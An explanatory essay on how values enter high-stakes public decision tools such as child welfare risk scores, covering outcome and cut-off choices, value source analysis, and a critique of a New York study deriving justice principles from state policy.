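# Designing high-stakes public decision tools from an institution's values

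## How public decision tools work and where values enter them

A decision tool is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation for officials to use when making a decision about a person. Courts use such tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, school systems to assign pupils to schools, job centres to sort job seekers, and welfare offices to check who qualifies for a benefit. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) surveys these uses and notes that many of them change the course of people's lives. A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously harm or help someone and is hard to undo, such as removing a child from home or refusing a benefit.

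*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the software behind public decision tools into five kinds: hand-coded systems, whose rules a programmer wrote; glass-box models, which learn from data but stay readable; black-box models, which also learn from data but are not readable; general-purpose systems; and agentic systems, which can take actions as well as give answers. The tools that predict risk in child protection mostly learn from past cases.

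Only a handful of American child welfare agencies have adopted such models, but the federal government wants more to do so. In August 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, which funds this work, awarded $6 million to ten state, tribal and city agencies for three-year pilots. Some will use the models to sort hotline calls and others to place foster children, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the Administration argues that most agencies still fill in risk forms by hand, that these forms take a long time and predict poorly, and that a model using existing case records is faster, more consistent and more accurate. Even if all of this is true, agencies would still have to decide what the model should predict and what staff should do with its predictions.

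### One call, step by step

Suppose a teacher phones a child protection hotline. A seven-year-old boy in her class has worn the same clothes for four days. He told her there was no dinner last night and that his mother sleeps all day. A screener at the hotline has to decide whether to send an investigator to the home, and her computer shows a score for the family, from 1 to 20. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool like this.

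Before a child welfare agency receives a call, someone has already chosen the outcome that its risk score predicts. The agency wants to know whether a child is in danger, but its databases only contain events that staff recorded, such as another call about the same child, a finding of neglect, or a removal to foster care. If the developers choose removal within two years, the model learns to predict what the agency itself tends to do, including its past mistakes. If they choose another call, it learns to predict whom people report, and people report some families more readily than others. Saxena and colleagues list poorly and inconsistently defined outcomes among the differences between public and commercial tools.

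Research reviewed in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that child welfare tools, because they predict maltreatment, focus on a family's problems and overlook its strengths. A developer could instead predict which families would do well with help. Which outcome to predict depends on what the agency is trying to achieve, so more data will not settle the choice.

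The next choice is which records to use. Agencies often collect them badly, and the records carry bias, Saxena and colleagues write. If the boy's mother has drawn food benefits and visited a public mental health clinic, county databases include both facts, but they have no record of a richer mother's visits to a private therapist. A statistician can show from these data that clinic visits improve the prediction, but not that an agency may fairly hold treatment against a parent. These choices can also pass unnoticed as technical details. In the Allegheny tool, according to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a "rather arbitrary" statistical threshold could have determined whether such histories counted at all.

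The developers then fit the model. In the simplest kind, the computer weights each recorded fact so that the totals are high for past cases that ended in the chosen outcome and low for the others. The boy's family might get four points for two earlier calls and three for the mother's age at his birth, and lose two because a grandmother lives in the house. The total is the family's score, say 17. It means only that the outcome occurred often among past families with similar entries. A more complicated model might predict better, but then nobody could explain to the mother why her family scored 17. How much accuracy the agency should give up to be able to explain the score depends on what it owes her.

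Hand-written rules can also discriminate, even when anyone can read them. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

### The cut-off and its two kinds of error

A score has no effect until the agency decides which scores lead to action. Wherever the agency sets that threshold, the tool will flag some families it should not have flagged (false positives) and miss some it should have flagged (false negatives).

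Suppose an agency receives 100 calls, and in 10 of them the child will come to serious harm if nobody steps in. With a low cut-off, the tool flags 8 of those 10 children and 18 of the 90 who are safe. With a higher cut-off, it flags only 4 of the safe children but misses 5 of the endangered ones instead of 2. The higher cut-off spares 14 families an investigation but leaves 3 more children in danger. These numbers come from data, but how many needless investigations an agency should accept to find one more endangered child is a judgement, and any cut-off implies an answer, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

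The results also depend on the base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. In the first example it was 10 in 100. Now suppose the same tool, with the low cut-off, screens 1,000 families of whom only 10 have a child in danger. It still finds 8 of the 10 and still wrongly flags one in five safe families, but that is now 198 of 990.

| Invented example | Families screened | Children in danger | Correct flags | False positives | False negatives |
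|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 100 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| High cut-off | 100 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Low cut-off, rarer harm | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 198 | 2 |

About three in ten flags are correct in the top row, but fewer than one in twenty-five is correct in the bottom row, even though the software is the same. The tool "finds 80% of children in danger" in both rows, so a developer who reports only that figure leaves out how often the flags are correct.

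Rare harms are common in this field. Rodriguez, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, discuss Birth Match, a tool that New York and other states have used to flag a newborn when the parent has previously lost parental rights or has another child in foster care. Citing earlier work, they report that the harm in question occurs in less than 1% of high-risk cases. Of 1,000 high-risk newborns, then, more than 990 would never have suffered it. (Their vocabulary needs care. They warn that child welfare leans towards "type II errors", which in statistics means false negatives, but their argument is about needless intervention, which is a false positive.)

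Budgets also affect the cutoff for getting help. Suppose an agency also uses the score to allocate 20 places in a family support programme, highest risk first. Twelve families fall in the top band and all get a place. The next band has 16 families for the remaining 8 places, so if the agency draws lots, each has a one-in-two chance. Families in lower bands get nothing. If four more families enter the top band, the chance in the second band drops to one in four, though nothing about those 16 families has changed. Moon and Guha (2026) generalise this arithmetic in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* and show that, under strict ranking, the gap between groups in their relative chances of getting help can grow without limit as places become scarcer.

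The alternative is to give each group a fixed share of the places, so that scarcity shuts no group out completely, but somebody then has to set the shares. The risk scores don't determine which scheme to use, so an agency can have an excellent model and still ration places badly.

### The worker and the family

Back at the hotline, the screener sees a score of 17. The teacher also mentioned that the mother has just started working nights, which would explain the sleeping, but the model does not use this information. The screener can follow the score or depart from it. Saxena and colleagues describe this discretion as a mixture of professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb. Screeners exercise it within the agency's procedures. An agency implicitly gives the score a good deal of authority if departing from a high score requires a supervisor's signature while following it takes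 one click.

Officials tend to play that authority down. Alex Adams, who heads the Administration for Children and Families, told StateScoop that the funded projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". That describes an intention, but how workers respond when they see a score is an empirical question. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues begin *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by noting that researchers know little about it.

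Suppose she sends the investigator, a stranger who visits the flat, opens the cupboards and asks the boy about his mother. The family may get food and a childcare place and be better off, or the investigator may find a tired woman with a new job and close the case. Even then, the visit may have harmed the boy. Rodriguez and colleagues read New York's rules as assuming that contact with the system is itself harmful to a child. The visit also leaves an entry in the database, which will raise the family's next score if the model counts earlier investigations.

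An agency can check the prediction by waiting to see whether the outcome occurs. To learn whether the visit helped the boy, it must first decide which parts of his life to compare, then compare them with how they would have gone without the visit.

### From a value to a requirement

So values enter at every step, usually through people who think they are making purely technical choices. Working on those values deliberately requires a few terms, and family unity can illustrate each one.

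A value is something an institution is committed to through its laws, rules and stated purposes. Family unity is one example, but it is too general for a developer to build a tool from. A principle is the working definition of a value in the institution's rules, and it specifies what the value requires in that setting. An agency might define family unity as "keeping children with their family when it's safe to do so", a phrase from the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). In New York, family unity also includes the possibility of reunification, because under one provision of state law a court order does not take away a parent's right to seek the child's return.

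A norm is a general rule of action or restraint that serves a value, such as "try to make the home safe before proposing removal". A design requirement is a property that the tool or its use must have, stated so that someone can check it. For example, the tool must not show a recommendation to remove a child until the worker has recorded which services she considered for the home. An auditor can check this by pulling fifty case files and counting how often the worker recorded the services first. Operationalising a value means defining it concretely enough to act on or measure.

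A tool's design depends mostly on the principle that defines what a value means. Two agencies might both say they value family unity, but one's rules might define it as living with the parents and the other's as living with any relative. A tool that sends a boy to live with his grandmother would meet only the second definition, so a designer who knows only that an agency "values family unity" cannot tell which tool to build.

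Rodriguez and colleagues build on this point. Drawing on a study of New York's child welfare policy, they argue that an institution's rules already contain working definitions of its values, and that these definitions should guide and limit the design of a tool so that designers do not bring in their own. Anyone can test the first claim by reading the rules. Someone could accept it and still reject the second, which is about authority, because rules can be unjust or out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves concede that the definitions in policy "may not always be the right" ones.

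### Why a general list of principles is not enough

Designers already have plenty of ethical guidance, most of it in lists. These lists are often called "AI ethics principles", but a principle in that phrase is a broad ideal, closer to what the terms above call a value. Rystrøm and colleagues offer a careful list of five public values: participation, procedural justice, human rights, quality of governance and responsibility. Their list works for telling kinds of software apart, but it wouldn't settle a choice between two models for the hotline tool. One model might find 8 of the 10 endangered children but give scores that nobody can explain. The other might find 6 but give scores that a screener can explain to a parent in two sentences. Quality of governance includes effectiveness, which is a reason to choose the first model, while procedural justice calls for reasons that a person can contest,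 which is a reason to choose the second. The list doesn't rank these values or set a minimum for either, so the team will choose by personal preference or by what the deadline allows, and can cite the list to support either choice.

Official documents have the same gap. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), which invited agencies to apply for the pilots, requires applicants to explain how they will set risk thresholds, when staff may override them and how the agency will re-examine the model's weights. But on ethics, it expresses interest in projects that use predictive analytics "ethically and with appropriate safeguards". That phrase is too general to help a designer choose between 18 false positives and 5 false negatives.

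An institution's own definitions can guide a designer better, but they don't always narrow the choices to one. The phrase "when it's safe to do so" ranks the two values, since the child stays with the family unless that is unsafe. It doesn't define "safe", though, and the hotline team still needs a number. Definitions in the same body of rules can also conflict. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that fairness may mean giving everyone the same thing and equity may mean giving everyone what they need. They say their framework next needs a method for resolving such conflicts.

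### Indiana's matching pilot

One of the ten federal grants shows how early these choices arise. Indiana's Department of Child Services received roughly $600,000 for a pilot that began on September 30, 2026. The state's announcement refers to predictive risk models in general. *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports more specifically that the pilot aims to use an algorithm to match foster children with compatible families. Staff will review the matches and can override them. The department thinks the tool will likely use AI, though confidentiality rules restrict its use of AI for now.

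Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living away from home in October 2026, and the number of foster homes has been falling faster than the number of children. Focal News reports that 228 children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours in 2025. Software for matching children with families has a mixed record. An earlier tool, Family-Match, was supposed to predict which adoptive families would stay together. An Associated Press investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2023) found that it had produced limited results, and two states dropped it.

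Indiana's algorithm would look for patterns in past placements that succeeded and try to repeat them. Someone at the department will have to define success. If success means staying in the same foster home, a placement that ended after four months because the child went back to his mother counts as a failure. An agency whose rules make returning children home the first aim would have to count it as a success.

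## Finding an institution's values in its laws and rules

Whoever defines a successful placement for Indiana will have her own opinions about foster care, as will the foster parents, the birth parents and the children. The department may have committed itself to something different from all of these. A designer who doesn't separate the department's commitments from these opinions can build her own preference into the tool while believing that it came from the department.

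Value source analysis is a method for distinguishing these sets of values. It belongs to value sensitive design, an approach developed since the mid-1990s to account for human values throughout technical design. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) sorts values by who holds them. Project values are those that a project explicitly agrees to support. They typically come from a public process or a funder's terms, and the team can later use them to judge the finished system. Designer values are the personal and professional values of the people doing the work. Stakeholder values are those of the people the system affects, including people who never use it, such as the mother whose score appears on the hotline screener's computer.

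A designer's value can be good but not belong in a particular project. Writing down the three sets of values separately reminds designers of this and shows where the sets conflict, so the team can deal with the conflicts before launch.

### UrbanSim and its designers

The founding example is UrbanSim, a program that projects how a city region will develop over twenty years or more. Planners describe a policy, such as a new rail line or an urban growth boundary, and UrbanSim estimates the resulting development, traffic and resource use. It presents the results as indicators, such as the acres of rural land that become urban each year.

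People fight over such plans. Borning, Friedman and Kahn, in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (2004), list some of what different groups want: open space, affordable housing, property rights, room for businesses to expand, and short commutes. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to representing the whole range of concerns, which meant treating environmental values and economic development even-handedly. Friedman and colleagues report that the team set up periodic design reviews to keep to that commitment.

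Fairness also affected the code. Some residents care a great deal about being able to walk to places, but a simulation needs a finer-grained map to model walking than driving. Borning and colleagues could have left walking out on technical grounds, but they reasoned that fairness required them to include it, because they had defined fairness partly as not favouring one mode of transport over another.

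The team also wanted interest groups to be able to argue their case inside the system without making the whole system look partisan. *Informing public deliberation* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2005) describes how they put technical descriptions of the indicators on one set of pages and organisations' opinions on another. An environmental group, a county government and an association of estate agents each had its own pages. The county wanted much the same things as the environmentalists, but it presented them as adopted public policy. A designer who recorded only their shared aims would miss this difference in standing.

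Friedman, Borning and colleagues tested the arrangement with twenty Seattle residents in *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*. Between 15% and 30% thought it would be all right for one organisation's pages to be the only information about the indicators, while 55% thought this of the complete system. The participants were few and well educated, and they were not taking part in a real planning decision. The interviews measured how legitimate the system looked to them and could not show whether the design reviews had kept the designers' own preferences out of the software.

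UrbanSim's designers had an easier job than the designers of a hotline tool. They chose the project's values themselves, and nobody objected, because hardly anyone will argue for a biased simulation. They could also leave residents' disagreements to the political process, since the program only informs a debate. The designers of a risk score have to take a position when the mother, the county and the child's lawyer disagree, because the score can't present each view separately.

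### A ready-made list or local discovery

Value sensitive design also comes with a list of values that often matter in computing. Rodriguez and colleagues count twelve. A list gets designers started quickly and gives discussing values some legitimacy in workplaces where nobody normally does it. But Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a list is always incomplete, and that people can misuse it to promote the listed values over others that are equally important.

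In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued for "value discovery", in which designers find out what matters in a particular setting before anyone deploys the technology there. They also criticized how many studies examined a tool's values only after people were using it. Designers can now ask stakeholders directly or use the list of values. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) notes strong support for asking stakeholders and also mentions the list.

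The objection has some force in child welfare. When New York courts appoint guardians or approve adoptions, they must choose people of the child's religion where practicable. A designer who started from a general list of values in computing would probably never look for a rule about religion.

Rodriguez and colleagues agree that designers should discover values before they build. But value discovery mostly involves individuals, and the researchers wanted the values of a whole system. They looked for these in administrative policy, meaning the statutes, rules and regulations that govern how the system operates. They argue that designers have overlooked this source, and they found no published value source analysis apart from the UrbanSim case.

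Laws and rules are one of several sources for an institution's values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists five groups whose values a designer might consider: the officials who deploy a system, the people it affects, the majority of the population, vulnerable groups and policymakers. Laws and regulations mainly record what policymakers decided.

### How the New York study worked

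The study's researchers first searched the Child Welfare Information Gateway, a federal service that summarises state law, for every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Its summaries work well as an index. *Cross-Reporting Among Agencies That Respond to Child Abuse and Neglect*, for example, lists the professions that must be represented on New York's investigation teams. The researchers selected every topic under child abuse and child welfare, left out adoption, and downloaded the full texts, which came to 23,298 documents and more than 13 million words. Some of the rules are as specific as Virginia's on the number of toilets in child welfare facilities.

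There was too much text to read closely, so the researchers first ran a topic model, a statistical program that finds words that tend to occur together. One topic might have "maltreatment", "harm" and "intent" among its most likely words. The program treats each paragraph as a mixture of a few topics and estimates both the topics and the mixtures from the text alone. The researchers had to set the number of topics, and they chose 74 using a rule of thumb that, as they point out, has no statistical guarantee. The exact number matters little because they used the topics only to draft a first set of labels for human readers.

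In the summer of 2021 the team read 379 New York policies. An expert and a novice read each document and labelled passages by theme, and the group met every week to settle differences. This produced 481 themes and, within them, 282 narrower ones. The researchers then picked the themes they thought would reveal most about justice and kept the 5,746 excerpts, each roughly a sentence long, that were labelled with at least one of them.

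They report choosing 15 themes, but their appendix lists 18. This miscount matters less than the label frequencies in that appendix: "Rules and Regulations" occurs 3,216 times, "Responsibilities of Child Protective Services" 173 times, "Assessment Rules" 101 times and "Removal without court order" six times. Judging by these labels, most of the excerpts concern how the system runs in general, and few concern the decisions that risk scores inform.

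In 2024 the lead author spent six months reading the excerpts for what they implied about justice, then three more months refining the results with a senior colleague. They had no fixed list of principles to look for, and they defined justice very broadly, as the right thing to do in the face of alleged abuse or neglect. Almost any rule in this field can count as a statement about justice in that sense. This helps explain why the results range from plain-language notices to religious faith.

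The last step was another computer search. A sentence embedding model converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cosine similarity (a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. For each principle, the researchers wrote search phrases, ranked the excerpts by similarity to them and took the top twenty. Two authors read these and chose the ones that fitted the principle.

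A search like this can find passages that a tired reader missed, but it can't show that a principle is mistaken, because the program returns twenty excerpts for any phrase, however poor the match. Some of the phrases are also odd choices. Those for "protecting from exposure to harm" were "equitable", "impartial", "dispassionate" and "objective", none of which concerns harm. More suitable words, such as "haven", "security" and "safeguard", appear under "well-being". A search for "impartial" will tend to find rules about impartial procedure, and one of the study's two examples of protection from harm is a rule that interviews with children should be "neutral and fact-finding". The lead author may well have picked out that sentence months earlier, but the search adds no independent support for reading it as a rule about harm.

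### Twelve principles of justice

Rodriguez and colleagues announce thirteen principles, but their table of definitions has twelve rows.

| Principle | What a rule of this kind does | Example from New York |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Sets what officials must or may not make public | A notice must be in plain English and Spanish |
| Well-being | Concerns health, usually the child's, physical or emotional | Foster parents must offer acceptance, kindness and understanding |
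| Dignified experience | Treats life as paramount | A guardian's powers do not limit a child's ability to consent to medical care |
| Autonomy of children | Leaves someone free to choose | A trial discharge from care needs the child's consent |
| Proprietary rights of family relations | Treats family members as belonging to one another | A parent may have a lawyer before signing over custody |
| Liberty of faith | Gives religion weight in decisions | Foster parents must respect the birth parents' religious wishes |
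| Relationships of care | Defines how people in a case are related | Siblings' emotional ties to each other |
| Protecting from exposure to harm | Aims to avoid harm | Interviewers must avoid questioning a child repeatedly |
| Standards for action | Adjudicates without taking a side | Due process for deciding when the state may intervene |
| Fairness | Fits a decision to the situation | A placement must meet standards of continuity and level of care |
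| Accountability | Names who is responsible and what follows if they fail | Staff can lose their jobs for not acknowledging the code of conduct |
| Equity | Recognises that a matter depends on context | An Indian custodian may prove that status through tribal custom |

Two of the labels change elsewhere in the study, from "dignified experience" to "right to life" and from "standards for action" to "ethics". The slips are small, but other people are supposed to design from these words. A developer trying to respect a "right to life" will look for different things from one trying to give children a dignified experience.

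The definitions of fairness and equity cause more trouble because both amount to taking context into account, which doesn't fit the contrast the authors later draw between equal treatment and treatment according to need. A designer deciding whether fairness requires treating two families alike would find opposite answers in the same study.

### From the rule to the principle

Fairness also shows how much detail can be lost when a rule is turned into a principle. New York's regulation on foster placements counts a placement as appropriate if it meets specific standards. In the text reproduced in Western New York Law Center's *430.11 Appropriateness of placement*, a group home is appropriate only if the child is at least ten, the placement is necessary because of the child's service needs or pregnancy, and a foster family home can't currently provide the services or supervision the child needs.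 Rodriguez and colleagues turn the regulation into a definition of fairness as a decision that suits its context. The regulation is more useful to a programmer, who can check a child's age and whether a foster home has the right services but can do very little with "suits its context".

The interview rule behind "protecting from exposure to harm" applies more narrowly than the principle suggests. It appears in New York State Senate's *Child advocacy centers established*, in a list of what special centres must provide for child victims of sexual abuse or serious physical abuse. (The phrase "comfortable, private setting", which the study uses for well-being, comes from the same list.) Under the law, these centres are meant to minimise trauma, which supports the view that repeated questioning can hurt a child. Rodriguez and colleagues go much further and conclude that the system assumes all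 contact with it is harmful.

The purpose clause for New York's child protective services makes that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. Casemine's *N.Y. Social Services Law § 411*, which has the text as of 2016, lists among its aims "to encourage more complete reporting" of suspected abuse and to investigate reports "swiftly and competently". More reports mean more contact. A legislature could want that and still think contact harmful, if it believed the harm was usually worth bearing to find children in danger. In that case the principle is a trade-off, and the designer needs to know its terms before she can choose a cut-off. The study's definition leaves those terms open, because it refers to avoiding harm "at any (or at a particular) cost".

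"Standards for action" keeps closer to its source. New York State Senate's *Purpose* contains the clause that opens the Family Court Act's article on child protection. The article is meant to help protect children from injury or mistreatment, and to provide due process for determining when the state may intervene against a parent's wishes. Defining this purpose as adjudicating between sides is a reasonable summary. From it the authors infer that intervention is a last resort, that the state carries the burden of proof, and that a tool's developer should carry a similar burden. The clause mentions neither a last resort nor a burden of proof. Other provisions may well establish both, and citing them would strengthen the argument.

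The study's evidence for "dignified experience" is thin. The sentence it cites comes from a provision that lets permanent guardians consent to a child's medical treatment. The New York State Senate's text includes a proviso that this does not limit a child's ability to consent to his or her own care under other law. The proviso preserves existing rights but creates no new ones. A designer would have to read the other law to learn when a child in New York can consent, and to what. The study cites the same sentence, with a different section number, as an example of children's autonomy.

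### The eight guidelines

From the principles, Rodriguez and colleagues draw eight guidelines for AI tools in human services, the field that includes child welfare and public assistance. In paraphrase, designers should:

1. define the best outcome as part of a process that nurtures and strengthens the person's main safe relationships;
2. publish documents on all of a tool's inputs and outputs that everyone involved can understand;
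3. care about the quality of a decision as much as its speed or precision, and leave the person better off than before;
4. treat each row of data as a real and independent person, whose future depends on the present and not on the past;
5. take the main measures of success from state and local policy, and work with other disciplines where those measures are qualitative;
6. examine a tool's results in the world before its statistical strengths;
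7. restrain the system's tendency towards needless intervention (the study's "type II errors") while still protecting the most vulnerable;
8. accept the burden of proving that the tool's output is the least harmful course of action.

Some of these follow closely from the rules. The second extends a requirement for plain, bilingual notices to software documentation, and an agency that owes parents a readable notice presumably owes them a readable score too. The fifth restates the study's method as advice.

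The fourth guideline is much further from the quoted rules. The authors derive it from the principles on well-being, consent, family ties and faith, but none of the rules they quote for these principles forbids officials to consider someone's past. A rule they quote under accountability allows it, since a parent's failure to meet certain obligations can be the basis for ending parental rights. New York law lets the past count in some decisions, so a guideline faithful to it would have to specify which parts of the past count, and for which decisions.

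Another problem is that Rodriguez and colleagues present the guidelines as upper and lower bounds for tools throughout human services, with examples from criminal justice and health care. But in discussing limitations, they warn readers not to assume that other states' rules express the same ideas of justice as New York's. The warning is better supported than the general claim, because if a system's values have to come from its own rules, a prison service can't take them from a foster care regulation.

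The study is useful for showing that ordinary regulations contain many working definitions on matters that no general list of values would cover. It is much less reliable as an account of what those definitions are. Whether the definitions should bind anyone, and whether anyone could test a tool against the guidelines, are separate questions.

### Repeating the study

Rodriguez and colleagues believe that others can repeat their method in other states, although reading the New York laws and rules took hundreds of hours. A second team should begin with current law. The New York collection dates from 2020, so a tool designed from it in late 2026 would be based on six-year-old rules. The team should also add court decisions, agency guidance and federal policy, which the researchers acknowledge are missing. Court decisions matter especially because judges settle what vague phrases mean.

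The new collection would need a firm policy on repealed laws. The first team had already gathered some of its data when it decided to include them. The collection would also need to record the rank of each rule, since a statute overrides a regulation, and a designer can learn more about an institution's values from a purpose clause than from a rule about the upkeep of a foster home. Readers should see the whole section of a law. For example, the sentence that the study quotes for fairness has little meaning without the subdivisions it refers to for its standards.

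Two people should then label the same passages separately before discussing them, and publish how often they agreed. Developers who will write software from an interpretation need to know whether another competent reader would have reached it, even though some qualitative researchers reasonably distrust agreement scores because interpretation isn't measurement. The New York team resolved its differences in meetings and doesn't report how often its members agreed, and one person did the first reading for justice.

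The team can easily improve the similarity search by first testing each set of phrases on excerpts that readers have already labelled. If the phrases for harm miss known rules about harm, they need to be changed. The team should also search for rules that count against each principle, such as the clause on more complete reporting, and publish the steps that link each guideline to the sentences behind it. The authors promise to release the top twenty excerpts for every principle, which would let outsiders check some of those steps.

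The largest gap in the New York study is that it covers only the institution, whereas a value source analysis covers the project, its designers and its stakeholders. The authors left a statement about their backgrounds out of this version to keep the submission anonymous. They recommend that future work include people with experience of the system.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found that in New York, Black families are the subject of hotline reports at higher rates than white families, and people who use publicly funded services are more likely to be reported than affluent people. Brooklyn Defender Services (2024), in joint testimony with other defenders' offices, asked the state legislature to abolish the legal duty of helping professionals to report suspected maltreatment. Until then, the offices want hotline staff to screen out reports that are legally deficient, duplicative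 or harassing. State law is meant to make reporting more complete, while these lawyers want fewer reports. A designer who read only the rules would miss the lawyers' position. A full analysis would record both positions and say who holds each.

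## Whether existing policy should bind the designers of a tool

A value source analysis can show that New York's legislature and the defenders' offices disagree about reporting, but it can't tell a designer whom to follow. Rodriguez and colleagues side with the institution. In their view, policy limits which values a tool may embody and also "predetermines" how the tool puts them into practice. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

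1. An agency uses a decision tool to exercise powers that the law gave to the agency.
2. Policy already fixes what the agency may do and why.
3. Designers have no mandate to replace those aims with their own.
4. Staff will set aside a tool that strays from policy.
5. Policy therefore sets the limits of design.

Hardly anyone would dispute the conclusion's modest claim, that designers may not build a tool that does what the rules forbid. Its more ambitious claim is that designers must also take their definitions of fairness, harm or family from the rules. Rodriguez and colleagues endorse this claim and expect tools with new definitions to fail "even if they improve upon definitions within policy".

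### Why designers should not choose the aims

When a county investigates a mother because of a score, her complaint is against the county, whoever wrote the software. This part of the argument is sound, but it is often unclear whose policy should bind the designer. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) describes a New York City system in which the state runs the hotline, federal law shapes the funding, and the city pays non-profit agencies to provide services and enter families' data. A designer trying to follow the institution's policy there would have to read at least three sets of rules.

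The claim about mandates is the strongest part of the argument. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a Dutch dissertation on how public bodies design such systems, calls the influence people gain by making design choices "designerly power". Designers usually know more about the system than anyone else, and their position gives them a direct say in it. They use this power arbitrarily when they decide as they wish and nobody can question them. Nouws counts officials, lawyers and policy staff as designers alongside programmers, so they too can use it arbitrarily.

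Australia's Robodebt scheme matched data to find supposed debts among people on welfare, and the government stopped it only after years of criticism and a Federal Court ruling. Nouws cites one scholar who blames bad design and another, Peter Whiteford, who argues that the design choices deliberately went against existing welfare policy. If Whiteford is right, holding the designers to that policy would have protected the recipients.

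Another argument for holding designers to existing policy is that good intentions could justify changes in either direction. A designer who thinks the county investigates too many poor families might quietly raise the cut-off for investigation, while one who thinks the county is too lenient might quietly lower it. Anyone who welcomes the first change because the designer meant well has little basis for objecting to the second, since that designer meant well too. Families can't vote either designer out. But this argument only rules out designers making such decisions alone and in secret, and doesn't show that the existing rules settle where the cut-off should be.

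### What the rules leave open

Nouws interviewed design teams in four Dutch public organisations and found that elected politicians rarely gave the direction they were supposed to give. Officials said the politicians had little interest in the subject or little knowledge of it, and stepped in mainly after a scandal or a new law. Officials then made choices partly to avoid bad publicity. One legal adviser, whose job included the ethics questions in an impact assessment, said of one such question, "I cannot answer it."

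Statutes cause the same difficulty when they name several aims without ranking them. A designer who accepts both aims of New York's child protection article, safety and due process, still doesn't know how many needless investigations to tolerate. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), on city governments' use of AI, similarly argues that public bodies have to justify trade-offs they can't resolve by optimising a single target. People find it hard to contest the choices behind a score once it looks objective.

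So the second step of the argument fails in many of the cases where a designer most needs help, and the third step works against the conclusion. If designers have no mandate to replace an agency's aims, they also have no mandate to rank them. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that a tool account for all of a system's principles and that its developers be explicit about how they prioritise them. Being explicit is valuable because it lets other people object, but they can do so only after the developers have ranked the principles.

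Written rules also differ from practice. Suppose an agency's rules require workers to look for a child's relatives before they call a foster home, but at two in the morning workers call foster homes because it is quicker. A model trained on the placement records will learn the habit rather than the rule. A designer who wants to follow policy will have to correct for this in the data, and staff may well find the resulting tool odd.

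Rodriguez and colleagues predict that staff will set aside tools that stray from policy, citing research showing that child welfare workers treat policy as paramount. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) complicates this prediction. It reports that screeners in Allegheny County relied more on what they knew about a family than on a score that didn't match what they were trying to decide. The score didn't fit the screeners' own aims, which may or may not be the county's written ones. Even if the prediction is right, it gives designers only a practical reason to respect policy. Staff can ignore a lawful tool and obey an unlawful one, so their behaviour doesn't show whether policy has authority.

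An example from Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that it can be hard even to tell when a tool departs from existing policy. In 2019 Rodriguez and two co-authors proposed studying families who leave the system without a confirmed case, to learn what they have in common. In their later study, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this would introduce a new value, family strengths, in "direct conflict" with protecting children from harm. Yet a tool that looked for family strengths seems a good way to follow the study's first guideline, on strengthening a child's safe relationships. If people who spent hundreds of hours on the rules can treat one aim as policy and a very similar one as a departure from it, a software contractor is unlikely to do better.

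### When the policy itself is the problem

Some critics think the rules are a poor source of values. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) argues that for Black and Indigenous families, child welfare operates much more as a "family regulation system". On this view, the system treats insecure housing, poor healthcare and low wages as parents' moral failings and tries to correct the parents.

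In New York City, nearly half of Black children will go through a child welfare investigation by the age of eighteen, and they are six times as likely as white children to do so, according to the Social Science Research Council's *biomedical surveillance in the child welfare system* (2025). The disparity doesn't by itself prove that any particular investigation was unjustified, because poverty and its dangers are also unevenly spread. The critics object that the state responds to those dangers by monitoring parents when it could provide them with housing.

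Abdurahman traces part of the problem to federal law. The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 lets states claim federal money for services meant to keep children out of foster care, regardless of family income. A child qualifies if they are at imminent risk of removal but could stay home safely with the services, and each state decides how to apply this description. Agencies therefore gain by classing more families as at risk, and they need data and predictions to find them. In 2019 the city's agency investigated over 84,000 children and removed about 4% of them, but it already had more than 45,000 enrolled in preventive services. Abdurahman regards much of this as surveillance presented as help.

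Abdurahman goes too far in inferring that, because other programmes (chiefly Medicaid) have to pay for services first, the Act has little left to fund except data collection and risk modelling. Medicaid doesn't cover every family or every parenting course. The rule about who pays first also weakens the incentive Abdurahman describes, since an agency can't claim the new money for services that another programme already funds.

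Even a weaker version of the criticism is awkward for Rodriguez and colleagues. If federal policy rewards prediction, as this year's pilot grants also do, a designer who follows policy will build more predictive tools. The study cites Abdurahman on this point, but its New York collection leaves out federal policy. Adding it would probably not satisfy Abdurahman, who warns against "allowing the carceral state to define the limit of our imagination".

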